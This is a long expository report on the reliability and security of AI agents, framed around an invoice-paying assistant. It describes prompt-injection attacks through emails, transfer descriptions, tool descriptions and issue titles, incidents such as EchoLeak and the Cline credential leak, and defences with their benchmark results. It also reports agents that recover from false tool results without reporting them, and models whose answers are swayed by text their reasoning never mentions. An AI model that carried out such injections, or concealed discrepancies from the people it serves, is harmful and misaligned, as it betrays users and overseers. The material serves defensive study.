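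Training Qwen3-8B with these rewards, on a mixture in which about 30% of the problems lacked a premise, raised its score to 51.7. Its accuracy on ordinary school mathematics was 91.5%, about two points lower than the version trained only to answer. In shorter training runs, increasing the share of faulty problems from 30% to 50% raised the score from 43.8 to 53.2 but lowered mathematics accuracy from 90% to 82%. The scores somewhat overstate the improvement because training and testing used the same five categories.

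The share of an assistant's queries that are justified depends on how many inputs are faulty. Suppose the assistant questions 70% of faulty invoices and 2% of sound ones. If 5% of 10,000 invoices are faulty, it raises 350 justified queries and 190 needless ones. If only 1% are faulty, it raises 70 justified queries and 198 needless ones.

A query is worth making when

p × L > k

where p is the chance that the invoice is wrong, L the loss that the query would prevent, and k the cost of answering it. At a 1% chance of error and 15 euros of staff time, the assistant should query invoices only where it could prevent a loss of more than 1,500 euros.

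Models rarely abstain on easy questions that are sound. In the study by Fan and colleagues, none declined more than 1.4% of the intact school problems, although Gemma 2 27B declined 11.5% of the intact competition problems. A model can also have a low rate of needless refusals because it answers everything. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' devices. The model declined only 0.7% of the sound questions but made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises.

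Counting how often an agent asks for clarification is a poor measure for the same reason. *CLEAT* (October 2026) trained an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. When the test also included clear instructions, the agent judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in how well they judged whether to ask.

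How much a clarifying question helps depends on what is unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise task completion by 15.4 percentage points when the goal is unclear and by 8 points when the background information is unclear. When a constraint is unclear, clarification would hardly change completion and would raise compliance by only 4.5 points. This is a risk for the invoice assistant, which could misunderstand a payment rule and still complete the payment.

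Agents that turn requests into database queries often stop asking clarifying questions too soon, according to *Beyond Correctness* (2026). Making them ask more improved their results, but each additional question helped less, and users could not answer some of the questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in software tasks, extra questions can also fill the context with irrelevant material. These studies concern incomplete requests, where the user usually knows what is missing. When an input may have been manipulated, the user may not know the answer, such as whether a supplier has changed banks.

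### When a tool returns a false result

A missing quantity leaves a visible gap. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) studies a harder case, in which a tool runs successfully but returns a plausible false result. Its benchmark, ToxicBench, puts a small program between an agent and its tools. The program runs the tool properly on a table of sales, campaign, stock or clinic data, then changes the result and passes it to the agent without an error message. In one example, Store B has the highest revenue, $450,000, but the agent receives that figure under Store A's name. The table stays intact, so an agent could find the correct result by rereading the rows.

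Other changes multiply a total by some factor, use the wrong denominator for a rate, or supply an outdated description of a column.

Tao and Yin ran a GPT model on 118 tasks in three agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. The agent attempted each task twice, once with true tool results and once with results that a program had altered.

| Framework | Success, true results | Success, altered results | Points lost | Runs that received a false result |
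|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 32 | 86% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39 | 74% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26 | 86% |

The drop in success rate understates the danger because the rates include runs in which no false result reached the agent. If those runs succeeded as often as the runs with true results, smolagents' success rate fell by about 53 points in the runs where a false result reached it.

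The effect of altered results also varied by model. On 34 numerical tasks in LangGraph, all three models tested scored 100% with true results. With altered results, GPT-5.4-mini fell to 32%, Qwen3.6-35B to 38% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 68%.

### A second attempt or an instruction to check

One remedy is to tell the agent to check its work, but this also gives it another try at the task, and the extra try may be what helps. Tao and Yin separated the two effects by running Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 118 tasks in four ways.

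| Method | What the second run receives | Success, altered results | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | No second run | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Plain second attempt | Only the original question | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Instruction to verify | The first answer, as an untrusted claim to check | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Verification with a checklist | The same, plus a list of things to check | 97% | 40 seconds |

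The plain second attempt did best, although it included no instruction to be suspicious. The program in this experiment altered only the first suitable result, so trying again could return true data, much as reloading a page can clear a passing glitch.

The 90% figure for the instruction to verify is probably too low. On a separate set of 20 tasks, people accepted all 20 answers produced with that instruction, while the automatic scorer accepted only 16. People also accepted all 20 answers from the plain second attempt, compared with 16 from the single run. The instruction therefore seems to help, but there is no good evidence that it helps more than trying again.

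The human scoring also shows that agents seldom report a problem. In 77 of the reviewed runs, the agent received a false result. It made a fresh check in 64 of these and recovered in 60, but its final response pointed out the discrepancy in only one. This is partly due to the design, since a plain second attempt is made without access to the first answer. Even so, a company that read only the answers would not learn that its tool was faulty.

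A further experiment varied the evidence directly, using 24 questions about public tables on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. Every agent began with false results, then some restarted from scratch while others reviewed the work so far. With true data at the second stage, 48 of 48 restarts and 47 of 48 reviews gave the right answer. When the program falsified every relevant value at the second stage too, both methods scored 0 out of 48.

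Tao and Yin also let the program alter each suitable result with a probability between 25% and 100%, so that checks could also return false data. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a fresh check and still adopted the false answer. Most of these agents had apparently looked for the correct answer and not found it. In 78 of the 101 runs, every relevant check returned altered data. The other 23 included at least one unaltered result, but the scorer could find the correct answer in only one of those runs.

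Checking is easier in ToxicBench than it would be in most companies, because its main tables have at most 12 rows. Every check also relies on these same tables, so if a table were wrong, even a careful agent would accept the error as correct.

### Whether confidence gives the error away

Checking everything roughly doubled the running time in ToxicBench. A company could save much of that extra time if the model's confidence fell whenever an input was false. Zhou, Medina and Chawla tested this in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2026), using three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Another model rewrote the passages accompanying 3,000 factual questions to include plausible falsehoods. Each test model then answered every question 15 times each with no passage, the true passage and the false passage.

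One of their measures of uncertainty is

EU = K / Σ (aₖ + 1)

where the aₖ are the raw scores that the model gives to the K likeliest next tokens. High scores count as strong evidence, so they make the uncertainty low. Zhou and colleagues looked at questions that a model mostly answered correctly without a passage and mostly wrongly with the false one. The uncertainty stayed low even as the answers became wrong. When a passage named an invented "Oliver Trump" as the winner of the 2024 US election, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the name with higher scores than it had given its answer without a passage.

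This makes sense if the scores reflect how clearly the context supports an answer, since a false passage can support an answer as clearly as a true one. Sampling more answers may not reveal the error either, because with false passages the models were often wrong in nearly all 15 attempts. Classifiers that read the models' internal activations identified unreliable answers better than the uncertainty scores did. But the similar probe that Bhandari and Lingthep tested did worse than chance under one kind of attack, so a company should not rely on such a classifier against someone trying to deceive it.

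### Whether the written reasoning gives it away

Something in the input can also influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its response. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. The sentence either gave made-up clinical evidence for a wrong answer or simply asserted that that answer was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they also recorded whether the model's visible response mentioned the added sentence.

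| Model | Chose the wrong answer, made-up evidence | Chose the wrong answer, bare assertion | Response did not mention evidence | Response did not mention assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the evidence did, and the responses mentioned it less often. In 61% to 88% of the responses that did not mention the assertion, the model had adopted the wrong answer. A clinician therefore has little reason to feel reassured when a response shows no sign of outside influence.

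Some deference is reasonable, since people usually have grounds for what they write in a medical record. GPT-5.4's deference also depended on the stated source. The model chose the wrong answer 71 points more often when the assertion was attributed to an authority, but only 4 points more often when it was attributed to a patient. However, the attribution was part of the same added sentence, and the model had no way to confirm it.

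The written reasoning revealed much more than the response. The two open models' reasoning mentioned the added sentence in 81% to 98% of cases. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, look for swayed answers, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. It caught 46% of swayed answers from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, or 78% after the researchers described the typical signs. It never caught more than 32% from visible responses. The 78% is optimistic because the description came from the same data as the test. Developers of leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, withhold the full reasoning, so their customers can't use this method.

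Even a model's full reasoning can hide the added sentence's influence. The researchers took 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 14B chose the wrong answer without mentioning the added sentence in its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the added sentence, and let the model finish 30 times. The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% when about the first third of the reasoning was attached if the sentence had given evidence, and when about the first 70% was attached if it had made an assertion. The partial reasoning was thus enough to lead the model to the wrong answer, although a reader could not have told from it where that answer came from.

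### Building the check around the assistant

Asking the invoice assistant "Are you sure?" is unlikely to help if it only rereads the invoice, which still lists 40 cartons. The company would do better to require the assistant to fetch the delivery note, and to have ordinary software hold the payment whenever the quantities differ. The software would then hold the payment even if the assistant notices the difference but doesn't report it.

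The delivery note has to be independent of the invoice, though. If a warehouse clerk had copied the quantity from the invoice, both documents would show 40, and the company would pay for two cartons it never received.

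## How deliberate manipulation reaches the model

A supplier who delivered 38 cartons and wants payment for 40 could mislead the assistant by forging a delivery note for 40, adding a sentence to the email telling the assistant not to look for the note, or tampering with the tool that fetches it. These attacks require access to different inputs and cause different failures, so a defence against one may do nothing against another.

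### Six kinds of attack on one invoice

| Attack | What the attacker writes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A request, typed from an employee's account, to ignore the rule on second approvals | The assistant obeys a user against the company's rules |
| Indirect prompt injection | An instruction in the supplier's email or PDF | The assistant obeys an outsider |
| False-data attack | A fraudster's account number on the invoice | The assistant reasons correctly from a false fact |
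| Slanted content | Praise for the supplier's reliability in a brochure | The assistant judges the supplier too favourably |
| Altered tool description | An extra "required step" in the payment tool's description | The assistant treats the step as part of using the tool |
| Altered image or sound | A faint pattern on a photographed delivery note | The software misreads what a person reads correctly |

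Direct and indirect injection differ in who the victim is. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and the target is usually the company that set the assistant's rules. In indirect injection, the attacker writes something that the assistant later reads on someone else's behalf, so an honest user can be the victim.

An outsider may need very little access to manipulate a model. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test in which the attacker only sent two euro cents to a customer of the bank Bunq, with an instruction in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the record and could then deliver a personalised phishing message. The account comes from a company that sells security for AI agents, but the weakness is easy to understand, since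 anyone who sends a customer money can write part of the bank's transaction record.

A filter that looks for commands will miss both false data and slanted content. A company can check data such as an account number against a record. Slanted content is harder to check, because a phrase like "an exceptionally dependable partner" is an opinion, and each fact in a slanted brochure may be true.

Images and sound allow changes that people overlook. Suppose a program reads a picture by computing a weighted sum of its n pixel values, where every weight has size w, and someone changes each pixel by a tiny amount ε. If all the changes push the sum in the same direction, it shifts by

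n × ε × w

If the changes are random, most of them cancel, and the typical shift is only about √n × ε × w. In a picture with a million pixels, the chosen pattern therefore has about 1,000 times the effect of random noise of the same strength. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they respond to small changes similarly enough for this to explain part of the problem. A voice message has a similar weakness because it also consists of many numbers.

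These changes are harder to use against the invoice assistant than one would expect from the arithmetic. The attacker usually has to know the model or have a similar one to practise on. Printing, photographing and compressing a document can also destroy a faint pattern. A supplier who controls the delivery note can more easily print "40" on it.

### Four properties of a secure agent

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* compares an agent to a compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the code, and computer scientists have proved this for one realistic compiler, CompCert. A secure agent's actions should likewise preserve what the user meant. The paper divides this aim into four properties.

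| Property | What it requires | A violation in the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user | The assistant forwards a customer list because the email requests it |
| Data flow integrity | Data in a tool call goes only where its origin permits | A reply to one supplier includes another supplier's prices |
| Judgement integrity | Decisions serve the user's aims and withstand hostile influence from untrusted material | Flattering language moves a supplier up the ranking |
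| Tool integrity | Each tool does what it declares and has no hidden effects | The currency converter also copies saved passwords |

Under instruction integrity, a user can delegate some authority, for example by telling an agent to follow a recipe. "Pay the latest invoice" also delegates authority, but its scope is unclear. Surely the agent may use the amount on the invoice but may not skip the second approval because of text in the invoice. The company has to decide whether the agent may also use the bank account on the invoice, and instruction integrity cannot be enforced until it does.

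The paper argues that the four properties together are sufficient. At each step, an agent reasons, constructs a tool call or runs a tool. Judgement integrity protects the reasoning, instruction and data flow integrity protect the tool call, and tool integrity protects its execution.

Altered tool descriptions fit this scheme awkwardly. If the payment tool's description contains an instruction for the assistant to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address, a tool that does so is behaving as declared. This violates instruction integrity, since no user asked for the copies, but a company that checks only whether its tools match their descriptions would miss it.

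Tool integrity addresses an attack that criminals already use. The paper cites ClawHavoc, a campaign to steal passwords and cryptocurrency by planting more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in the public catalogue for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. It also cites an audit of 42,447 add-ons that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, though most of these vulnerabilities are presumably honest mistakes rather than attacks.

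### The judgement condition

The paper states judgement integrity as an equation:

J(q, d + δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the material the agent has to read, δ is something added to that material, and J is the agent's decision. The equation must hold for every task-irrelevant δ, meaning any δ that does not change the answer a correct reasoner would give.

Suppose the agent is asked to score a research paper from 1 to 10 and gives it a 5. Its author then adds a claim that leading experts consider it the best work in the field. The proofs and experiments haven't changed, so the score should still be 5. If it rises to 7, the agent has violated the condition.

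A model may give different scores to the same paper, so one review of each version is not enough to compare them. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two averages of 20 reviews has a standard error of about 0.3. A rise of 0.3 could therefore easily be chance, but a rise of two points almost certainly would not be.

The result also depends on what counts as the decision, which the paper allows to be a score, a ranking or a verdict of accept or reject. If the cutoff is 6, a bias of two points changes the verdict on a submission that deserved a 5 but not on one that deserved a 3. An agent tested only on its verdicts for weak submissions could appear unbiased, so scores are a better test.

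The definition's weakness is that someone must decide which changes are irrelevant. The claim about experts is irrelevant to judging the proofs, but if true, it is good evidence of how influential the paper will be. Rewriting a confusing paragraph doesn't change the technical contribution, but many review forms also ask about clarity. The definition refers to the answer of a correct reasoner, but nobody has that answer for a paper review, and experienced reviewers often disagree.

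The paper anticipates the objection that judgement integrity is too vague. It replies that judgement is harder to formalise than tool calls because the agent has to read the untrusted material to do its work, and that defining the property exposes a gap that existing defences don't address. This is a good reason to name the property, but it doesn't help a tester who has to judge a borderline sentence.

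The condition is most useful when the tester adds material that nobody would consider relevant. Akimitsu's irrelevant passages in economics problems come close to this ideal because each problem had a fixed answer. A company could do the same by asking its assistant to rank suppliers on price and delivery time alone, then adding compliments to one supplier's brochure.

A second difficulty is that whether the condition covers false data depends on what the correct reasoner is assumed to know. If the reasoner sees only the invoice, a false account number changes the right answer, so it is relevant and the condition does not apply. All four properties could then hold while the assistant pays a fraudster. If the reasoner also knows the supplier's real account, the false number is irrelevant and the assistant must ignore it, which it can't do from the invoice alone. A data flow rule that accepts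 account numbers only from the company's own records would prevent the fraudulent payment, unless the fraudster had already changed those records.

### Whether the route makes a difference

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, tested whether models respond differently to the same malicious instruction when it arrives by a different route. They gave 98 attacks to 10 open-weight models, once in the user's message and once in a tool's description or output, keeping the wording and available tools the same. An attack counted as successful only if the model made the tool call the attacker wanted. When they removed the malicious text, no model made that call.

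Five of the models came from developers who advertise tool use as a main aim of training. Attacks on these agent-trained models succeeded 52.5% of the time in the user's message and about 41% of the time through tools. For the five general-purpose models, the rates were 77.7% and about 42%. The two groups were therefore about equally vulnerable through tools, but the agent-trained models obeyed attacks in the user's message less often. This is why attack success dropped less between the two routes for the agent-trained models, the result Syed and Yasaei emphasise.

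Attacks in tool descriptions succeeded much more often than attacks in tool outputs. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data. The two rates come from separate sets of attacks, 50 for descriptions and 24 for outputs. Readers can also use the differences reported in the study to calculate how often each set succeeded in the user's message.

| Models and attack set | In the user's message | Through the tool | Share of success kept |
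|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-trained, descriptions | 60% | 53% | 88% |
| Agent-trained, outputs | 26% | 7% | 26% |
| General-purpose, descriptions | 90% | 46% | 51% |
| General-purpose, outputs | 43% | 17% | 38% |

The attacks written for descriptions were more than twice as successful even when placed in the user's message, so much of the gap comes from the attacks themselves. The last column, which adjusts for this, still shows a large effect of location in agent-trained models but only a modest one in general-purpose models.

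An attack through a tool's description can succeed even if the assistant never uses the tool. When Syed and Yasaei presented the altered description as catalogue text for a tool that the model could not call, about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. The invoice company should therefore review the description of every tool it connects, including those it doesn't expect the assistant to need.

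The absolute rates are weak evidence about any real product. On 379 cases from another benchmark, MCPTox, which uses genuine tools with realistic names, attacks on the same 10 models succeeded between 1.8% and 20.8% of the time. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found average attack success rates between 72% and almost 100% on eight models from 2024 and 2025, using 32 cases. Newer models may do better, but one result is likely to remain relevant. Each of the eight models completed the user's own task in more than 90% of cases, so a user who checked only the finished work would seldom have noticed the attack.

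### Demonstrations and real harm

In the best-known demonstration, EchoLeak, the security company Aim Labs found in January 2025 that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's messages and files, send confidential data to an outsider. The attack worked when an employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, and the employee didn't have to click anything. Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed it publicly in June.

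*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes what it calls the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system. The only known thefts were the researchers' own tests. The flaw's entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. These scores measure how much damage an attacker could do. The entry also lists exploitation as "none", based on an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA three days after publication.

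The absence of known victims is weaker evidence that an attack was never used when the attack leaves few traces. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration from 2025 against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a Gmail account. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the stolen data could leave without any trace in the user's browser or their company's logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of a public campaign against victims, but a company that had been attacked might have found nothing in its own logs.

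In December 2025, Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, set up a language model to sort the problem reports that anyone could submit on its public project page, and allowed the model to run commands. The researcher Adnan Khan warned Cline on 1 January 2026 that an instruction in a report's title could hijack the model and expose the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Cline did not act until Khan made the flaw public on 9 February, and it then deleted the wrong credential. Eight days later, someone used the credential it should have deleted to publish an unauthorised version of the software, which also installed OpenClaw on users' computers.

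That version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, which probably overstates the number of machines because automated systems download software too. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the added program was not malicious and nobody accessed user data. The harm was limited, but people did receive an agent with wide access to their computers without agreeing to it. Cline explains how an injected instruction could have led to the credential but does not trace the intruder's own steps, so prompt injection is the likely but unproven cause.

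The people affected installed an update from a company whose AI assistant had read a stranger's text. They had not asked an AI system to read anything themselves. Similarly, if the invoice assistant could edit its company's supplier list, one hostile email could misdirect payments made by other staff.

The writer can also be a legitimate business. In early December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had answered ordinary queries with a request to AI agents. The request was for the user's login name, the computer's internet address and the agent's own operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). Alibaba Cloud said the request was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop sending such prompts. The developer provided none of the information, and there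 is no evidence that any agent did.

The developer also checked that the response came from Alibaba Cloud's own servers and that the certificate was valid. An assistant that trusted every authenticated source would have had no reason to refuse.

### How common the attacks are

The large search by Khodayari and colleagues gives the best picture of injections on the public web. They combined their main archive with results from two search engines for internet-connected devices, for a total of 15,387 confirmed injections. They then sorted the injections by apparent aim, and some had more than one.

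| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content or personal information | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Attempts to steal data made up less than 0.1% of the total. In the main archive, website operators placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites, and only about 2% came from visitors' comments. Much of what the researchers found is therefore a dispute between website operators and the AI systems that read their sites, with few signs of organised crime.

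Most of these attempts would fail. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. The models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when its structure was intact. The structure presumably helps because it shows that a sentence came from a comment or a header and not from the article.

Google reached a similar conclusion from its own scan of the web. It found many pranks and attempts to promote businesses, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, most of them crude. The more advanced methods researchers published in 2025 had not appeared in significant numbers. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can use agents too.

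Both searches covered only public pages, so they cannot measure how often attackers use private email, shared documents or company databases. They would also miss most slanted content and false-data attacks, such as a forged invoice with a fraudster's account number, because these need no telltale phrase.

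## Sanitising inputs

Most of the injections that researchers confirmed on the public web were hidden from human readers. Software can remove much of this hidden text before the model reads it, without judging whether the text is hostile. More thorough sanitisation also changes text that people can see, which stops more attacks but may remove information the assistant needs.

### Removing what a person would not see

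Character normalisation replaces unusual characters with ordinary ones. Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of almost all writing systems, contains many variants of the same letter and some invisible characters. A common procedure, NFKC, converts most variants to the plain form, and a further step can delete the invisible characters. The resulting text looks much the same to a person, but a program searching it for a name or phrase is more likely to find a match.

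Normalisation can damage numbers. NFKC turns 10² into 102 and 1½ into 11⁄2, which would matter on an invoice for 1½ hours of work. Deleting invisible characters also breaks some Persian words, which need an invisible character between certain letters. NFKC doesn't merge the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic "а", although they look identical, because they belong to different alphabets. A false supplier name with one Cyrillic letter would therefore still look right to a clerk. It is safer to read the amounts before normalising the text, and to query any name that mixes alphabets.

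Rendering goes further by drawing the invoice as a picture, then using character recognition to turn the picture back into text. The model therefore never receives anything a person could not see. But it also loses the addresses behind links, and character recognition introduces errors.

Flattening a page into plain text also removes the structure that helped models resist injections in the web trials described earlier. The highest success rates in those trials were 1.1% with structure and 8% without. At those rates, about one in 100 injections would succeed on structured pages. If rendering removed the roughly 70 that are hidden but left the other 30 as plain text, two or three would succeed. It is better to remove the hidden text and keep the structure.

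### Rewording text and re-encoding images

Some attacks depend on an exact sequence of characters or pixels that a search program found by trial and error, so even slight changes can break them. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists paraphrasing among the early defences of this kind. A model rewrites the input in other words, which destroys the exact sequence. But a malicious instruction in ordinary language survives, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. The rewriting model might also obey the hostile text it reads. Paraphrasing can lower accuracy even when there is no attack, as the robustness test described earlier showed.

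Re-tokenising splits the same text into different tokens. A model that normally reads "probable" as one token might receive "prob" and "able". In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) re-tokenised mathematics and programming problems given to OLMo-2 7B, an open model. The model usually still understood the task. Unusual splits could lower its accuracy on easy problems, but they also led to some correct solutions that ordinary sampling had missed.

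Jain and colleagues did not test re-tokenising as a defence, but their results suggest that it would do little against plain instructions. A model that still understands the user's question will probably understand the attacker's instructions too. They also found that stronger models generally stay stronger when text is split in unusual ways, so better models are unlikely to remove this limitation. Re-tokenising could even backfire, since unusual splits helped text get past safety filters in earlier work they cite.

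Shrinking an image can remove faint patterns added by an attacker. Suppose a pattern makes neighbouring pixels alternately lighter and darker by the same amount. If the software replaces each block of four pixels with their average, this pattern disappears, but a pattern that lightens the whole block survives at full strength. Saving an image in a compressed format such as JPEG also discards fine detail. These steps work best against attackers who did not expect them.

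The fine detail may include something the company needs. A decimal point about 0.4 millimetres wide covers three pixels in a scan at 200 dots per inch, but less than one after the software shrinks the scan to a quarter of its width. An invoice for 1200.00 euros could then look like one for 120000. Some pictures also show different content after a particular program shrinks them, so a reviewer should look at the version the model receives.

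### Having a second model delete instructions

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) uses a second model, the guard, to check an email or tool result for injected instructions and copy out any it finds. Ordinary software then deletes the copied words from the original. Unlike a detector that only blocks suspicious input, this lets the agent use the rest of the content.

The guard may not copy spaces and punctuation exactly, so the software looks for the same words in the same order, with anything between them. This could delete legitimate text if the first quoted word also appears earlier in the email.

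Shi and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack scenarios in which agents handle banking, travel, chat and office tasks. The agent itself ran on GPT-4.1. An attack counted as successful if any of four standard versions worked.

| Guard model | Clean results wrongly flagged | Injections missed | User's task completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
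| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.2% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 76.4% | 0.1% |

GPT-4.1 was excellent at detecting injected instructions when used as a guard, although more than half of the attacks on an undefended agent running the same model succeeded. Detecting an injected instruction is evidently easier than ignoring one while doing another task.

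Weaker guards did much worse. GPT-3.5 did not recognise the term "prompt injection". Adding a definition cut the share of injections it missed from 60% to 16%, but raised its false positive rate from 0.1% to 11%. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 63% of clean results when it answered directly and missed 76% of injections when it reasoned first.

In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to copy out an input while omitting any injections. The filter also reads the user's request to determine which commands belong in the input, because deleting every command would empty an email titled "TODOs for the week". Early versions invented endings for text that stopped abruptly, or repeated themselves endlessly, until the researchers added training examples and a special end marker.

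Filtering a structured file as a whole could make it unreadable to other software, so the researchers filter each field separately. In their tests, DataFilter reduced average attack success from over 40% to about 2% and lowered usefulness by about 1%. DataFilter has a disadvantage for invoices because a model that copies out an account number can get a digit wrong, whereas PromptArmor leaves the remaining text untouched.

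Both methods did much worse when Geng and colleagues tested them on 13 sets of tasks, including answering questions, summarising and completing code. The injected tasks fitted the surrounding text, such as a false notice that the user's subscription had expired. The table gives averages and includes PISanitizer, another method that removes injected text. The plain attack states only the attacker's task, the fixed attack combines several known tricks, and the adaptive attack rewrites the injected text after each failure.

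| Defence | Task score, no attack | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, plain | Attack success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 56% | 99% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 50% | 92% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 37% | 58% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 11% | 86% |

PromptArmor did not reduce task performance in these tests, but it stopped few attacks. DataFilter stopped more attacks but sometimes removed material that the task needed. It lowered the score from 100% to 34% on a task that involved finding the right passage in a long text, and from 61% to 21% on code completion. The 1% loss its developers measured does not hold for every kind of task.

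The type of attack probably explains much of the difference between the two evaluations of PromptArmor. When Geng and colleagues ran PromptArmor on AgentDojo, it reduced attack success from 42% to 6%. A guard weaker than GPT-4.1 could explain part of the rest. Shi and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which succeeded only 0.3% of the time against PromptArmor. This was not a strong test, because the adaptive attack succeeded 37% of the time against an undefended agent, compared with 70% for the same method without the adaptation.

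Deleting instructions from inputs does little to protect against false facts. When Geng and colleagues planted false answers in retrieved documents, the attack succeeded 81% of the time without a defence, 82% with PromptArmor and 78% with DataFilter. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* credits PromptArmor with partial protection against biased judgements, but only when an explicit instruction causes the bias. If a document simply praises a supplier, PromptArmor has no instruction to delete.

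### Extracting only typed fields

Typed extraction discards the original text and passes on only a few fields, each with a stated type. The company might allow five fields for the invoice.

| Field | What passes | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A number up to 10,000 | Give a false amount |
| Date | A calendar date | Give a false date |
| Currency | One code from a list | Choose the wrong code |
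| Account | An account number with valid check digits | Give the attacker's own account |
| Note | Up to 200 characters of text | Write an instruction |

The software rejects a sentence entered in the amount or date field. Like a parameterised query, this check limits what the input can express. An amount of up to 10,000 euros, in whole cents, has about a million possible values, or about 20 bits of information. A date within one year carries fewer than 9 bits. A note of 200 ordinary keyboard characters can carry about 1,300 bits, enough for a detailed instruction.

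The company could drop the note, but it would lose messages such as "Two cartons missing, credit to follow". As a compromise, it could replace the note with a category from a fixed list, such as delivery problem, payment terms, change of bank or other. A clerk would read the original note whenever the category could affect the payment. The supplier could still make the assistant stop for this check, but could not send it text of its own.

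In *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, February 2026), the main agent declares in advance which fields it wants from a tool's result, and their types. A separate, short-lived worker model then reads the raw result, such as a PDF, and fills in the fields without access to the conversation or the user's request. Only this structured answer goes back to the main agent.

The worker may need other tools to complete the fields. Another model, the validator, approves or refuses any tool call that would change something, such as sending an email. The validator receives the user's request and a list of earlier calls, but not the untrusted text. If it refuses a call, a sanitiser deletes any passages in that text that look like instructions, and the worker starts again, up to a fixed number of times.

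Keeping raw text out of the main agent's context matters because the agent rereads its context at every step. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, injections succeeded 61% of the time when placed in the first result and 15% when placed in the second.

Wen and colleagues then removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. These results are for AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the model.

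| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.66% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.78% |
| Without validator and sanitiser | 56.1% | 2.19% |
| Without validator, sanitising every result | 50.9% | 0.18% |
| Without separate workers | 62.5% | 8.62% |

Separate workers with typed answers provide most of the protection. On their own, they reduce attack success from 30.66% to 2.19%, but they also reduce task completion by about seven points. Sanitising every result stops the most attacks but lowers completion by almost 13 points, so it is better to sanitise only after the validator has refused something. The full system completes slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, perhaps because its context is shorter, but it uses about four times as many tokens.

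The 0.78% is a simple average over AgentDojo's four settings. In banking, the setting closest to the invoice assistant, attacks succeeded 2.78% of the time. When another model kept rewriting the attack in response to failures, the average rose to 2.06% and the banking figure to 6.94%.

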